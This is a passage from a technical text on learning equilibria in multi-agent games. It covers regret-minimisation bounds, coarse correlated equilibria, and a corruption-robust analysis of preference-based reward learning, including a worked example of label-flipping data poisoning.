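In Chicken, the starting point determines which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose agent 1 initially dares with probability 0.30 and agent 2 with probability 0.31. Both probabilities rise at first, but agent 2's rises faster. Agent 1's eventually falls, and the agents end up at the equilibrium in which only agent 2 dares. Swapping the starting probabilities leads to the equilibrium in which only agent 1 dares.

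In a zero-sum game with a mixed equilibrium, the agents' strategies may never converge. In Garrido-Merchán's simulation of such a game, a measure of distance from the equilibrium grows from 0.036 to 1.202 over 2,000 steps. The return stays at zero, so a learning curve would wrongly suggest that training had converged.

In best-response iteration, an agent switches at once to the best policy against the others' current policies instead of moving toward it gradually. Whether the process converges can depend on the order of moves. If both agents in Chicken start by yielding and respond simultaneously, both dare in the next round, both yield in the one after, and so on forever. If they take turns, they reach an equilibrium after one switch. In matching pennies, the agents keep cycling even when they take turns.

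A more elaborate version, policy-space response oracles, keeps every policy it has trained. It estimates a payoff table for those policies and solves the smaller game that the table defines. It then trains a best response to that solution and adds it to the set. The solution can be a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game, but it may be far from an equilibrium of the full game until the set contains the important deviations.

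Whatever method produced a joint policy, checking it is much easier than finding it. Once the other agents' policies are frozen, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. In a small game with a known model, backward induction solves this problem exactly, and repeating it for each agent gives the Nash gap. In a larger game, a developer can train a new policy $\pi_i'$ for each agent by reinforcement learning and add up the gains:

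$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\; V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi}\right) \le \mathrm{Gap}(\pi).$$

The sum is only a lower bound because training may miss the best deviation. A large sum proves that the policy is not close to an equilibrium. Unless the training was thorough, a small sum is not convincing evidence that the policy is close to one. Training several times from different starting points, including the agent's current policy, makes missing the best deviation less likely.

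The Nash gap and the total payoff can rank policies differently. Suppose each agent in Chicken dares with probability 0.3. The total payoff is 9.66, above the mixed equilibrium's 9.33. But each agent earns 4.83 and could earn 4.9 if it alone switched to always daring, so the Nash gap, summed over both agents, is 0.14.

When only learned rewards are available, the check measures the gap in the estimated game. A best response trained on these rewards may exploit errors in the reward model and show a gain that does not exist. Training may also miss a good deviation that the model undervalues. Valuing deviations with the high estimates and the current policy with the low ones protects against missed deviations but causes more false alarms. If the learner can still collect comparisons, the trained deviations show which comparisons it needs most.

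## Computing a coarse correlated equilibrium from the learned payoffs

The CCE conditions of a one-step game are linear inequalities, so once the learner has estimated the payoffs, a standard linear program can find a solution. When there are too many joint actions to list, the usual alternative is to simulate the agents playing the estimated game against each other, with each agent adjusting its policy to keep its regret low, and then average their joint play. Both methods avoid the PPAD-hardness of computing a Nash equilibrium.

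### Why low regret gives a CCE

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned over the past rounds by playing its best single fixed action. Suppose each agent $i$ plays policy $x_i^t$ in round $t$, randomising independently of the others, and let $u_i^t(a_i)$ be the expected payoff of action $a_i$ against the others' policies in that round. After $T$ rounds, agent $i$'s regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[u_i^t(a_i') - \sum_{a_i} x_i^t(a_i)\,u_i^t(a_i)\Bigr].$$

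Now pick one of the $T$ rounds at random and have every agent use its policy from that round. The resulting distribution over joint actions is

$$\bar p(a) = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{j=1}^{n} x_j^t(a_j).$$

An agent that commits to $a_i'$ doesn't know which round came up, and the others still act as they did in that round. Its gain is therefore an average over the rounds:

$$\sum_a \bar p(a)\bigl[u_i(a_i',a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr] = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[u_i^t(a_i') - \sum_{a_i} x_i^t(a_i)\,u_i^t(a_i)\Bigr].$$

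For the best $a_i'$, the right-hand side equals $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)/T$, so if every agent's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from $\bar p$. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) states the same identity for the largest gain over all agents.

The average has to be over joint play. Suppose two agents in Chicken alternate, with only agent 1 daring in odd rounds and only agent 2 in even rounds. The average of their joint play is the coin toss over who dares, which earns each agent 4.5 and is a CCE. If we averaged each agent's policy separately, each would independently dare half the time. They would crash in a quarter of runs and earn 3.75 each, which is not a CCE because either could get 4 by always yielding.

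Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because, as shown earlier, the gap depends only on how often each agent plays each of its actions. The agents' separate averages therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium. In general, low regret leads only to a CCE, though Garrido-Merchán remarks that people often credit this kind of self-play with reaching the stricter correlated equilibrium. Reaching a correlated equilibrium requires low swap regret. Swap regret compares how well an agent did with how well it would have done if it had replaced each action with another every time it played it.

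### Hedge

The simplest way to keep regret low is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. Each agent starts with equal probabilities and, after every round, multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its payoff:

$$x_i^{t+1}(a_i) = \frac{x_i^t(a_i)\,e^{\eta u_i^t(a_i)}}{\sum_{b} x_i^t(b)\,e^{\eta u_i^t(b)}}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the agent reacts. An agent needs to know only how well each of its own actions would have done, so the other agents' payoffs can stay private.

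For payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret bound takes a few lines to prove. Let $A$ be the agent's number of actions, and let $W_t$ be the sum over its actions of $e^{\eta U_t(a)}$, where $U_t(a)$ is the total payoff that action $a$ would have earned in the first $t$ rounds. Then $W_0 = A$, and $W_T$ is at least $e^{\eta \max_a U_T(a)}$. In each round, $\ln W_t$ rises by at most $\eta$ times the payoff the agent expects, plus $\eta^2/8$, by a standard inequality for bounded random variables (Hoeffding's lemma). Adding up the rounds and rearranging gives

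$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) \le \frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} = \sqrt{\frac{T \ln A}{2}} \quad\text{for } \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln A}{T}}.$$

An agent therefore needs $\ln A/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds to bring its average regret down to $\varepsilon$. With 10 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 11,500 rounds at a step size of 0.04. Li and colleagues quote a looser regret bound of $2\sqrt{T\log A}$, which would give about 92,000 rounds. Neither bound depends on the number of other agents, but the CCE gap summed over five agents can reach 0.05 if each can gain 0.01.

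Hedge finds a CCE but gives the designer little control over which one. In Chicken, two agents that start by choosing each action with probability 1/2 always see the same payoffs, so their policies stay identical. Their probability of daring falls towards 1/3, and their average play approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives each agent a payoff of 14/3. If their starting probabilities differ slightly, they drift towards one of the pure equilibria instead. Neither run finds the signal that gives each agent 5.25.

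### Optimistic Hedge and the rates of 2026

Hedge's average regret falls like $1/\sqrt T$, and the worst case really is that slow: Chen and Peng proved it for games with two agents and two actions each. The $\sqrt T$ bound allows for an opponent that picks payoffs to hurt the agent, however, whereas in self-play the other agents also move in small steps. This round's payoffs are then a good forecast of the next round's. Optimistic Hedge uses that forecast by counting the latest payoffs twice and removing the extra copy a round later:

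$$x_i^{t+1}(a_i) \propto x_i^t(a_i)\,\exp\bigl(\eta\,[\,2u_i^t(a_i) - u_i^{t-1}(a_i)\,]\bigr).$$

Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, proved that if all $n$ agents use this rule with a small enough step size, each has regret of order $n\log A\,\log^4 T$. The average play therefore approaches a CCE at a rate of nearly $1/T$. The analysis starts from a bound of the form

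$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) \le \frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \frac{2\eta}{3} D - \frac{\eta}{3} V,$$

where $D$ measures how much the payoffs change from round to round and $V$ how much they differ between actions. (These constants come from the later version in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026).) If $D$ is at most half of $V$ plus a small remainder, the last two terms nearly cancel. Most of the work goes into showing that smooth self-play keeps $D$ that small.

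Ha's *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) cut the regret bound's dependence on $T$ to a single logarithm. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, removed the dependence with a rule that forecasts payoffs from several moving averages of past rounds. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, independently found another rule with a bound independent of $T$, and their bound is smaller.

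Ha then proved that plain Optimistic Hedge also has constant regret at a small enough fixed step size, but the proof gives no value for the constant. Dagan and colleagues showed that with two agents, a suitable step size keeps regret to order $A\log A$ however long they play, but with three or more, some games force regret exponential in $nA$, whatever small step size the agents share. The step size that works for two agents can make one agent's regret grow linearly once a third joins. The lower bound uses payoffs that oscillate so quickly that the forecast is out of phase and doubles the weight of the wrong round.

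Ha and Luo (2026) avoid this in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* by letting each agent change its step size. An agent reduces its step size when a smoothed version of its regret moves far from zero in either direction, even when the agent is doing unusually well. This keeps the other agents' payoffs predictable and limits every agent's regret to $5120\sqrt n\log A$ at any horizon. A different algorithm by Soleymani and Piliouras had already achieved a regret bound of the same order.

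| Method | Order of each agent's regret | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $\sqrt{T\log A}$ | standard |
| Optimistic Hedge | $n\log A\,\log^4 T$ | Daskalakis and colleagues |
| Optimistic Hedge, step size set by $T$ | $\sqrt n\log A\,\log T$ | Ha; Dagan and colleagues |
| Moving-average forecasts | $n^{21}\log^4 A$ | Liu and colleagues |
| Discounted higher-order forecasts | $n^3\log^2 A$ | Abbadi and colleagues |
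| Adaptive Optimistic Hedge | $\sqrt n\log A$ | Ha and Luo |

These advances matter less for payoffs learned from comparisons than they appear to in the table. With five agents, ten actions and a target gain of 0.01, Ha and Luo's bound requires about 2.6 million rounds, against 11,500 for plain Hedge. Their bound requires fewer rounds than Hedge's only when the target is below about 0.00004, where both need some 600 million. The newer methods may do much better in practice than these worst-case constants imply. However, even an exact CCE of the estimated game inherits the errors in the learned payoffs, and few preference datasets are accurate enough to justify reducing the solver error to 0.00004.

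### The linear program

With five agents and ten actions each, the linear program has 100,000 variables, one per joint action, and 50 inequalities, which ordinary software can solve. With ten such agents, it has 10 billion variables and 100 inequalities. In *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium*, Fang, Deshwal and Yu (2025) cite this growth as the reason to look for approximations in the closely related program for correlated equilibria.

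Regret minimisation stores each agent's probabilities in each round instead of writing out the joint distribution, and a randomly drawn round number serves as the shared signal. Over 11,500 rounds, this takes 575,000 numbers with five agents, which is more than the linear program needs, but the total only doubles to 1.15 million with ten agents.

Computing $u_i^t(a_i)$ exactly takes time as well as memory, because it means averaging over all the others' joint actions. The solver can avoid this by sampling an action for each agent and looking up the payoff of every alternative against that sample. Li and colleagues show that an older sampling algorithm, which Grigoriadis and Khachiyan designed for zero-sum games, finds a CCE with about $nA/\varepsilon^2$ payoff queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 500,000 queries for five agents, as many as there are entries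 in the full payoff table. For ten agents it is a million, while the table has 100 billion entries. A learned reward model suits this approach because it can calculate the payoff of any joint action on request.

In games small enough for it, the linear program lets the designer choose among the CCEs, for example by maximising total payoff. It can also take account of gaps in the data. With $\underline u_i$ and $\overline u_i$ for the pessimistic and optimistic payoff estimates, the correlated policy with the smallest estimated gap solves

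$$\min_{p,\,z\ge 0} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i \ge \sum_a p(a)\bigl[\overline u_i(a_i',a_{-i}) - \underline u_i(a)\bigr] \;\text{ for every } i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

This is still a linear program, with only $n$ extra variables. The same minimisation over product policies made the Nash search impractical.

In the earlier run on Chicken, this program returns the same policy as the search over product policies, with an estimated gap of 0.8. If Hedge runs on the midpoints of the payoff intervals and starts from equal probabilities, it moves toward the mixed equilibrium instead. That equilibrium has an estimated gap of 3.29 because it puts probability on the poorly covered outcome. Low regret protects against missing data only if the solver's payoffs account for the uncertainty.

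### Solving a multi-step game backwards

In a Markov game, the learner must compute one such solution for every state and step. It again works backwards from the last step. At each state, it finds a CCE of the stage game and uses the agents' expected payoffs under that CCE as the state's values when it solves the previous step.

The combined policy is a CCE of the whole game if the agents draw a fresh signal at each step. To see why, suppose that no agent can gain by deviating at step $h+1$ or later. An agent that deviates at step $h$ then gets at most the payoff that the stage game assigns to its new action, and the stage solution rules out a gain from that action. Repeating the argument back to the first step covers every deviation, including those that react to earlier play. If an agent can gain up to $\varepsilon$ by deviating from each stage solution, it can gain at most $H\varepsilon$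 in the whole game.

The earlier game with three agents and four steps was far too large for the Nash search, but computing a coarse correlated equilibrium for it takes only 20 linear programs with 27 variables each. Hedge would be a poor choice here. To keep the total gain below 0.01, it must solve each stage game to within 0.0025. Payoffs at the first step range from 0 to 4, so Hedge's bound calls for about 1.4 million rounds in each first-step game.

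Nika and colleagues build their CCE algorithm for corrupted preference data on the same backward pass. At each state, they set up a stage game from the high and low value estimates, run Optimistic Hedge for $T_2$ rounds, and keep the average joint policy. The solver adds a term of order $Hn^2/T_2$, up to logarithmic factors, to the bound on the CCE gap. With five agents and four steps, 10,000 rounds reduce this term to about 0.01, ignoring constants. The solver is a separate component, so a newer one could replace it, but the errors from the data would remain.

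Solving one state at a time creates a coverage problem, as it did for Nash equilibria, because a late choice changes the earlier stage games. Adding a second step to Cui and Du's pair of zero-sum games, in which the data omit only down-left, shows how this can go wrong. After up-right, each agent can cooperate or not. If both cooperate, each gets 1. An agent that cooperates alone loses 3, and an agent that does not cooperate gets 0.

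Playing up-right and then cooperating is a Nash equilibrium, since switching at the first step gains an agent only 0.25 and forfeits the 1. The data cover this equilibrium and every unilateral deviation from it. But if Hedge starts from equal probabilities at the second step, cooperating loses 1 on average, so both agents learn not to cooperate. The second step then adds nothing, and the first step reverts to Cui and Du's original pair, in which no policy can guarantee a gap below 0.25 without data on down-left. Nika and colleagues state their CCE guarantee under unilateral coverage, but the example suggests that a backward pass needs more than this in games with several steps, such as uniform coverage or a rule that steers late choices towards the covered equilibrium.

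### V-learning

The backward pass uses estimates of the payoff and next state for each joint action. Agents that can play while they learn can instead use V-learning, which doesn't need these estimates. Jin, Liu and colleagues (*V-Learning*, 2021) and Song and colleagues analysed versions of it at about the same time.

Each agent keeps one value $V_h(s)$ and one policy for every state and step. On its $t$-th visit to state $s$ at step $h$, it draws an action from the policy, observes its own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and updates

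$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\bigl[r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\bigr], \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

The bonus $\beta_t$ keeps the values of rarely visited states high, which draws the agents towards them. Each agent caps the value at the largest total reward still possible. It then treats $r + V_{h+1}(s')$ as the payoff of the action it took and passes it to a bandit algorithm, a regret minimiser that uses only the payoff of the chosen action. Each agent runs a separate bandit algorithm for each state and step, and doesn't need to observe the other agents' actions or rewards.

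After training, the agents reproduce a weighted average of their joint play. They use a shared random seed to select a past episode. At each step, they look up the visits to the current state before that episode, use the seed to draw one, with more weight on recent visits, and play the policies they had then. The episode containing that visit becomes the selected episode for the next step. All the agents see the same states and use the same seed, so they always pick the same visit, which correlates their actions.

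Both papers prove that about $H^5 S \max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for a CCE, where $S$ is the number of states, $A_i$ is agent $i$'s number of actions and $\varepsilon$ is the most any agent could still gain by deviating. An earlier method that estimated the whole game needed about $H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$. With five agents, ten actions each, 20 states and ten steps, the first formula gives a number 20,000 times smaller. The product disappears because each agent only has to compare its own actions with one another, given whatever the other agents are doing. All the agents learn from the same episodes, so the agent with the most actions determines how many they need. The query bounds described earlier rule out a similar reduction for Nash equilibria in general.

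V-learning has to store past policies, so its memory use grows with the number of episodes. Jin and colleagues concede that this can be a drawback with few agents. V-learning also requires live play and a reward at every step, and a fixed set of comparisons provides neither. A learner could run it inside a simulator built from the learned rewards and transitions, but that would reduce the number of simulated episodes needed, not the number of comparisons. The data would still have to support the learned payoffs in every state the agents reach.

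### Stationary policies and independent learners

All the methods above produce policies that depend on the step as well as the state. Games without a fixed end often call for a stationary policy, which depends only on the state. Rewards in such games are usually discounted, so a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard when the equilibrium conditions must hold at every state, even with two agents, a discount of 1/2 and a fixed error. The proof uses turn-based games, in which only one agent acts at each state. There are then no actions to correlate, so a stationary CCE is a stationary Nash equilibrium and just as hard to find.

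*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem remains PPAD-complete when a single agent controls all the transitions, both agents affect the rewards, and each has two actions. Alternating control is therefore not the only source of the difficulty.

With a finite horizon, the backward pass defines each stage game using later values that are already fixed. Under a stationary policy, however, the values that define the stage game at a state depend on the policy at that same state, and there is no last step from which to start.

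Dropping the requirement of stationarity also makes discounted games manageable, though each step then needs its own policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first $H$ steps is worth at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 1/2$, if agents follow a policy computed backwards over eight steps and then play arbitrarily, no agent can gain more than 0.008 by deviating, apart from any error in the stage solutions. For $\gamma = 0.99$, limiting the gain to 0.01 takes 917 steps.

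The second obstacle arises when agents learn independently. In a one-step game, each agent can guarantee itself low regret by running Hedge. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that this does not extend to Markov games when regret counts deviations that react to the history of play. Unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm that the agents run independently guarantees low regret for all of them, even if the game is known.

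The proof has the agents repeat a one-step game over many steps. If every agent had low regret over $T$ episodes, their average play would be a mixture of $T$ product policies, with one policy drawn for each whole episode. A deviating agent could work out which policy was in use from the others' early actions, losing an amount of payoff that grows only with $\log T$. From then on, the others' actions would look independent to that agent. It could fail to gain from deviating only if the policies were close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-step game, so the algorithm would have solved the hard problem of finding one.

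The backward pass and V-learning avoid this because they make a new draw at every step. If each stage solution mixes 11,500 rounds of Hedge, four steps allow more than $10^{16}$ sequences of draws. In the backward pass the draws are independent, so inferring earlier draws doesn't help an agent later.

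## Both targets on the same corrupted data

So far, every label has been an uncorrupted sample from the Bradley-Terry model. Real preference data contain careless answers, and someone who wants to steer the agents may plant false ones. Nika and colleagues allow for both. They give guarantees for a Nash equilibrium and for a CCE from the same dataset, so their paper is the most direct comparison of the two targets in preference learning. According to their theorems, switching to a CCE adds one small term to the error bound and removes the search over all product policies. Their published proof does not fully support the CCE theorem, mainly because of how it handles the stage games.

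### What the attacker can do

The clean dataset has $N$ records, each with two trajectories and one label per agent. An attacker reads all the records and may then replace up to $\varepsilon N$ of them with anything, where $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. The attacker can flip labels, invent trajectories or both. Falsifying every agent's label in a record counts as only one replacement.

Deliberate corruption is worse than random noise because the attacker can concentrate on the comparisons that matter. Suppose a dataset on Chicken has 10,000 records, and 500 of them compare mutual yielding with agent 1 daring alone. The true payoffs differ by 1, so agent 1 prefers daring in about 365 of the 500. If the attacker flips 200 of those 365 labels, which is 2% of the dataset, only 165 still favour daring. The best-fitting payoff difference is then −0.7, so daring appears to lower agent 1's payoff when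 it actually raises it by 1. The altered labels look like honest labels from a game with a lower payoff for daring, so no algorithm can detect the attack from these records. Collecting more data does not help if the attacker corrupts the same share of it.

Smaller attacks do proportionally less damage. Ten flipped labels lower the estimate from 1 to about 0.9, and 20 lower it to about 0.8, so in general no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. The damage also depends on coverage. If half the dataset consisted of this one comparison, the attacker would need 200 flips to lower the estimate to 0.8.

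Nika and colleagues assume a linear Markov game, in which the transition probabilities, like the rewards, are linear in the known features:

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \psi(s,a), \nu_h(s')\rangle.$$

The expected value of the next state is then also linear in the features, so a regression with $d$ weights per step can estimate it. Any small game fits this description if it has one feature for each state and joint action, but $d$ is then as large as the payoff table, and the error bounds grow with $d$. Nika and colleagues assume linearity because the usual corruption model for nonlinear value functions relies on observed rewards, and because they know of no robust likelihood method beyond generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression.

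### Nash equilibrium with uniform coverage

The reward step comes from an earlier single-agent paper by the same five researchers, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Ordinary logistic regression fits all the labels. Trimmed maximum likelihood searches for the reward weights together with the $(1-\varepsilon)N$ records that they explain best:

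$$\tilde\theta_i = \arg\max_{\theta}\;\max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\; \sum_{k \in S} \log \sigma\bigl(y_{i,k}\langle\theta, x_k\rangle\bigr).$$

Finding the exact maximum is hard in general. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) describes a simple heuristic in which the learner repeatedly keeps the records that are most likely under its current weights and refits the weights to those records. Mandal and colleagues stop when a round improves the likelihood by less than $\varepsilon^2$, which takes at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Because the trajectories may also be corrupted, they first rescale the features using a robust estimate of the features' covariance and filter out the outliers.

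Trimming would not undo the attack on Chicken above, because the labels that fit worst there are the honest ones in favour of daring. The guarantee excludes such cases by assuming uniform coverage. Roughly, the data must contain enough variation in every direction of the feature space to outweigh the corrupted share fivefold. The weights are then accurate to within

$$O\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\xi_R}\,e^{\,H + \sqrt{\log(n/2\delta\varepsilon)}}\right),$$

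where $\xi_R$ measures the coverage of feature differences and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure.

For each state and joint action, the learner takes the lowest and highest rewards that this error allows. It then runs the backward induction from the Nash search, using robust instead of ordinary regression, and returns the product policy with the smallest estimated gap. The Nash gap has one term of order $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ and one of order $1/\sqrt N$, both proportional to the number of agents. The first term is almost linear in $\varepsilon$, since $e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$ grows more slowly than any power of $1/\varepsilon$. The factor $e^H$, which the paper's summary table omits, is about 55 for four steps and 22,000 for ten.

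### Nash equilibrium with unilateral coverage

When the data cover only a Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$ and the unilateral deviations from it, the trimmed estimate can be far from the true weights in directions that the data miss. The learner therefore uses a wider confidence set. It keeps every $\theta$ whose average log-likelihood on the data is at most

$$\zeta = 6\varepsilon H\sqrt d + \frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{HN}{\delta}$$

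below that of the trimmed estimate.

The square root in the unilateral bounds comes from this set. The likelihood is flat near its maximum, so an error of $\Delta$ in a payoff difference lowers the average log-likelihood by an amount proportional to $\Delta^2$. For a true difference of 1, a drop of 0.01 per label allows an error of about 0.32, and a drop of 0.0001 allows 0.032. Reducing the corruption a hundredfold therefore reduces the error only tenfold. The table compares this rate with the nearly linear one and with a slower rate from the single-agent paper, leaving out all other factors.

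| Share of records altered | $\varepsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$ | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.086 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.01% | 0.0021 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000041 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

The learner must still choose which reward in the set to use. With one agent, Mandal and colleagues look for the reward under which the learner does worst relative to a reference policy. One of their methods estimates the gradient by running a robust reinforcement learning algorithm on many randomly perturbed rewards. It reaches the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ rate and needs about $H^{3/2}d^5/\varepsilon^3$ runs of that algorithm, or 800 billion for four steps, ten features and 1% corruption. Their other method gets the gradient from a linear program for the optimal policy and reaches the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate. According to Nika and colleagues, no comparable theory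 exists for Markov games.

The learner instead looks for the reward in the set under which $\pi^*$ has the largest gap, using projected gradient ascent. Each step moves the reward weights in the direction that raises the gap, then returns them to the nearest point in the set. The correct direction is the difference in expected features between an agent's best deviation and $\pi^*$. Since $\pi^*$ is unknown, the learner substitutes the difference in average features between the two behaviour policies, computed with a robust mean. It takes $T_1$ steps and averages the weights.

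This substitute does not depend on the current weights or the agent, so the ascent pushes every agent's reward in the same fixed direction, towards favouring one behaviour policy over the other. If both trajectories in each pair come from the same behaviour policy, as in Zhang and colleagues' setting, this push is zero apart from estimation error, and the weights stay near their random starting point. The guarantee seems to hold without the ascent. Nika and colleagues prove that $\pi^*$ has a gap of order $\sqrt\varepsilon + 1/\sqrt N$ under every reward in the set, so a learner could use any of them.

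With the chosen reward, the learner again searches all product policies for the smallest estimated gap, this time with error bars that widen where coverage is thin. The proof shows that the returned policy has a small gap under the learned reward, then uses this result as if it applied to the true reward. This step is weak because the data need not cover the returned policy, so its gap could differ under the two rewards. The learner already examines every product policy, so it could fix this by scoring each one with the reward in the set that makes its gap largest. Apart from errors in the transitions, the returned policy's true gap would then be at most the worst-case gap of $\pi^*$, and the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate would still hold.

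### Comparing the bounds

For the CCE target, the learner uses the same reward step and then works backwards through the stage games, running Optimistic Hedge for $T_2$ rounds on each. Let $C_R$ and $C_P$ measure how well the data cover the equilibrium and its deviations, for rewards and transitions respectively, and let

$$K = C_R^{-1/2} + C_P^{-1/2} + T_1^{-1/2}.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, the two theorems under unilateral coverage give these bounds:

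| Source of error | Bound on the Nash gap | Bound on the CCE gap |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | $K H^{5/2} n d^{3/4}\sqrt\varepsilon$ | the same |
| Limited data | $K H^2 n \sqrt{\mathrm{poly}(d)/N}$ | the same |
| Equilibrium solver | none | $H n^2/T_2$ |

The Nash bound has no solver term because it assumes that the search over product policies finds the exact minimum.

The earlier estimate of 0.01 for the solver term, with five agents, four steps and 10,000 rounds, left out a factor of $\log A\,\log^4 T_2$, where $A$ is the number of actions. This factor makes a large difference at practical values of $T_2$. For ten actions per agent:

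| Rounds $T_2$ | $Hn^2/T_2$ | With the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.01 | 166 |
| $10^6$ | 0.0001 | 8.4 |
| $10^8$ | 0.000001 | 0.27 |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.00000001 | 0.0065 |

The designer can make the solver term as small as they like by using more computing time, but not the corruption term. With ten features, $C_R = C_P = 1$ and a large $T_1$, the corruption term is about $1{,}800\sqrt\varepsilon$, or 180 when 1% of the records are false. Total rewards in this game lie between about −12.6 and 12.6, so the gap can never exceed 126, and a bound of 180 gives no information about it. For the term to fall to 1, the corrupted share would have to be below one record in three million. The theorem also omits a constant for the flat ends of the logistic curve, which in the worst case is about $e^{2H\sqrt d}$, or $10^{11}$ here. The bounds are useful for seeing how the error scales, but not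 for predicting its size.

The running time of the CCE procedure is of order

$$(nd)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)} + (T_1 + nH)\bigl(\mathrm{poly}(N, d, 1/\varepsilon) + H T_2 \max_i A_i\bigr).$$

Only the first term is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It probably comes from the robust covariance estimate inside trimmed maximum likelihood, a step that the Nash procedure shares. It does not come from the equilibrium solver, because it contains neither $T_2$ nor the number of actions. For five agents and ten features, it is about 70 million at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $4 \times 10^{15}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Oddly, the term grows as the data get cleaner, but a learner can run the method with a larger $\varepsilon$ than the true one and accept a weaker guarantee.

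The CCE target removes the loop over product policies. The formula leaves out some of the computation that replaces it, since the learner must solve a stage game at every relevant state and average over the other agents' joint actions to set up each game.

### Two different gaps

The two bounds limit different quantities, even though they look alike. In Chicken, the signal with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 is an exact CCE. If the agents lose the signal and each independently dares a quarter of the time, as often as before, each earns about 5.06 but could earn 5.25 by always daring. The Nash gap of this product policy, summed over both agents, is 0.375. A bound on the CCE gap therefore doesn't guarantee a small Nash gap when agents have to randomise separately.

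A product policy with a small Nash gap also has a small CCE gap, so the output of the Nash procedure meets both targets. Because the statistical terms are the same, the CCE theorem allows faster computation but doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. In principle, it could be enough for the data to cover a CCE and its deviations, but the theorem still assumes that they cover a Nash equilibrium.

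### The stage losses in the CCE proof

At a given state and step, Nika and colleagues define a loss for each agent:

$$\mathcal L_i(a_i^\dagger, a_i') = \mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\left[\overline Q_i(a_i^\dagger, a_{-i}) - \underline Q_i(a_i', a_{-i})\right].$$

This is the optimistic value of deviating to $a_i^\dagger$ minus the pessimistic value of playing $a_i'$. The average is over the other agents' actions at the same step, which the solver is supposed to determine.

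The paper's pseudocode computes the losses once, from the initial random policy, and keeps them fixed while the solver runs. Each agent therefore learns its best response to that initial policy, regardless of what the others are learning. In Chicken, if each agent initially dares half the time, yielding earns 4 and daring earns 3.5, so both learn to yield. Mutual yielding has a CCE gap of 2, and neither perfect payoff estimates nor more rounds would reduce it. If both initially dare less than a third of the time, both learn to dare and crash.

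The proof in the appendix instead evaluates the losses at the policy the solver returns and treats them as fixed. But low regret against those losses would make each agent's policy nearly a best response to the others' returned policies, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. A fast solver that achieved this in every game would solve a PPAD-complete problem. The proof then compares the output with $\pi^*$ as if the same losses applied, although the other agents behave differently under $\pi^*$. It also assumes, as the Nash proof does, that the rewards in the confidence set agree about the returned policy.

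The solver is easy to correct. In the standard regret argument, each agent's payoffs change every round with the others' current policies. Chen and Zhang's CCE algorithm for clean data from one-step games updates payoffs this way. In each round, an agent sets its policy by multiplying each action's probability under its reference policy by $e^{\eta \bar u}$ and rescaling, where $\bar u$ is the average estimated payoff the action would have earned so far against the others' policies. The algorithm outputs the average of the agents' joint play over $T$ rounds, and its optimisation error falls like $\log T/T$.

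Correcting the solver does not justify the comparison with $\pi^*$, because a low-regret solver may settle on a CCE that uses poorly covered joint actions. In a one-step game, the learner can instead choose the weights $p$ on joint actions to minimise the worst-case gap directly:

$$\min_p\; \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{a_i'}\max_{\theta_i \in \Theta_i} \sum_a p(a)\bigl[u_{\theta_i}(a_i',a_{-i}) - u_{\theta_i}(a)\bigr],$$

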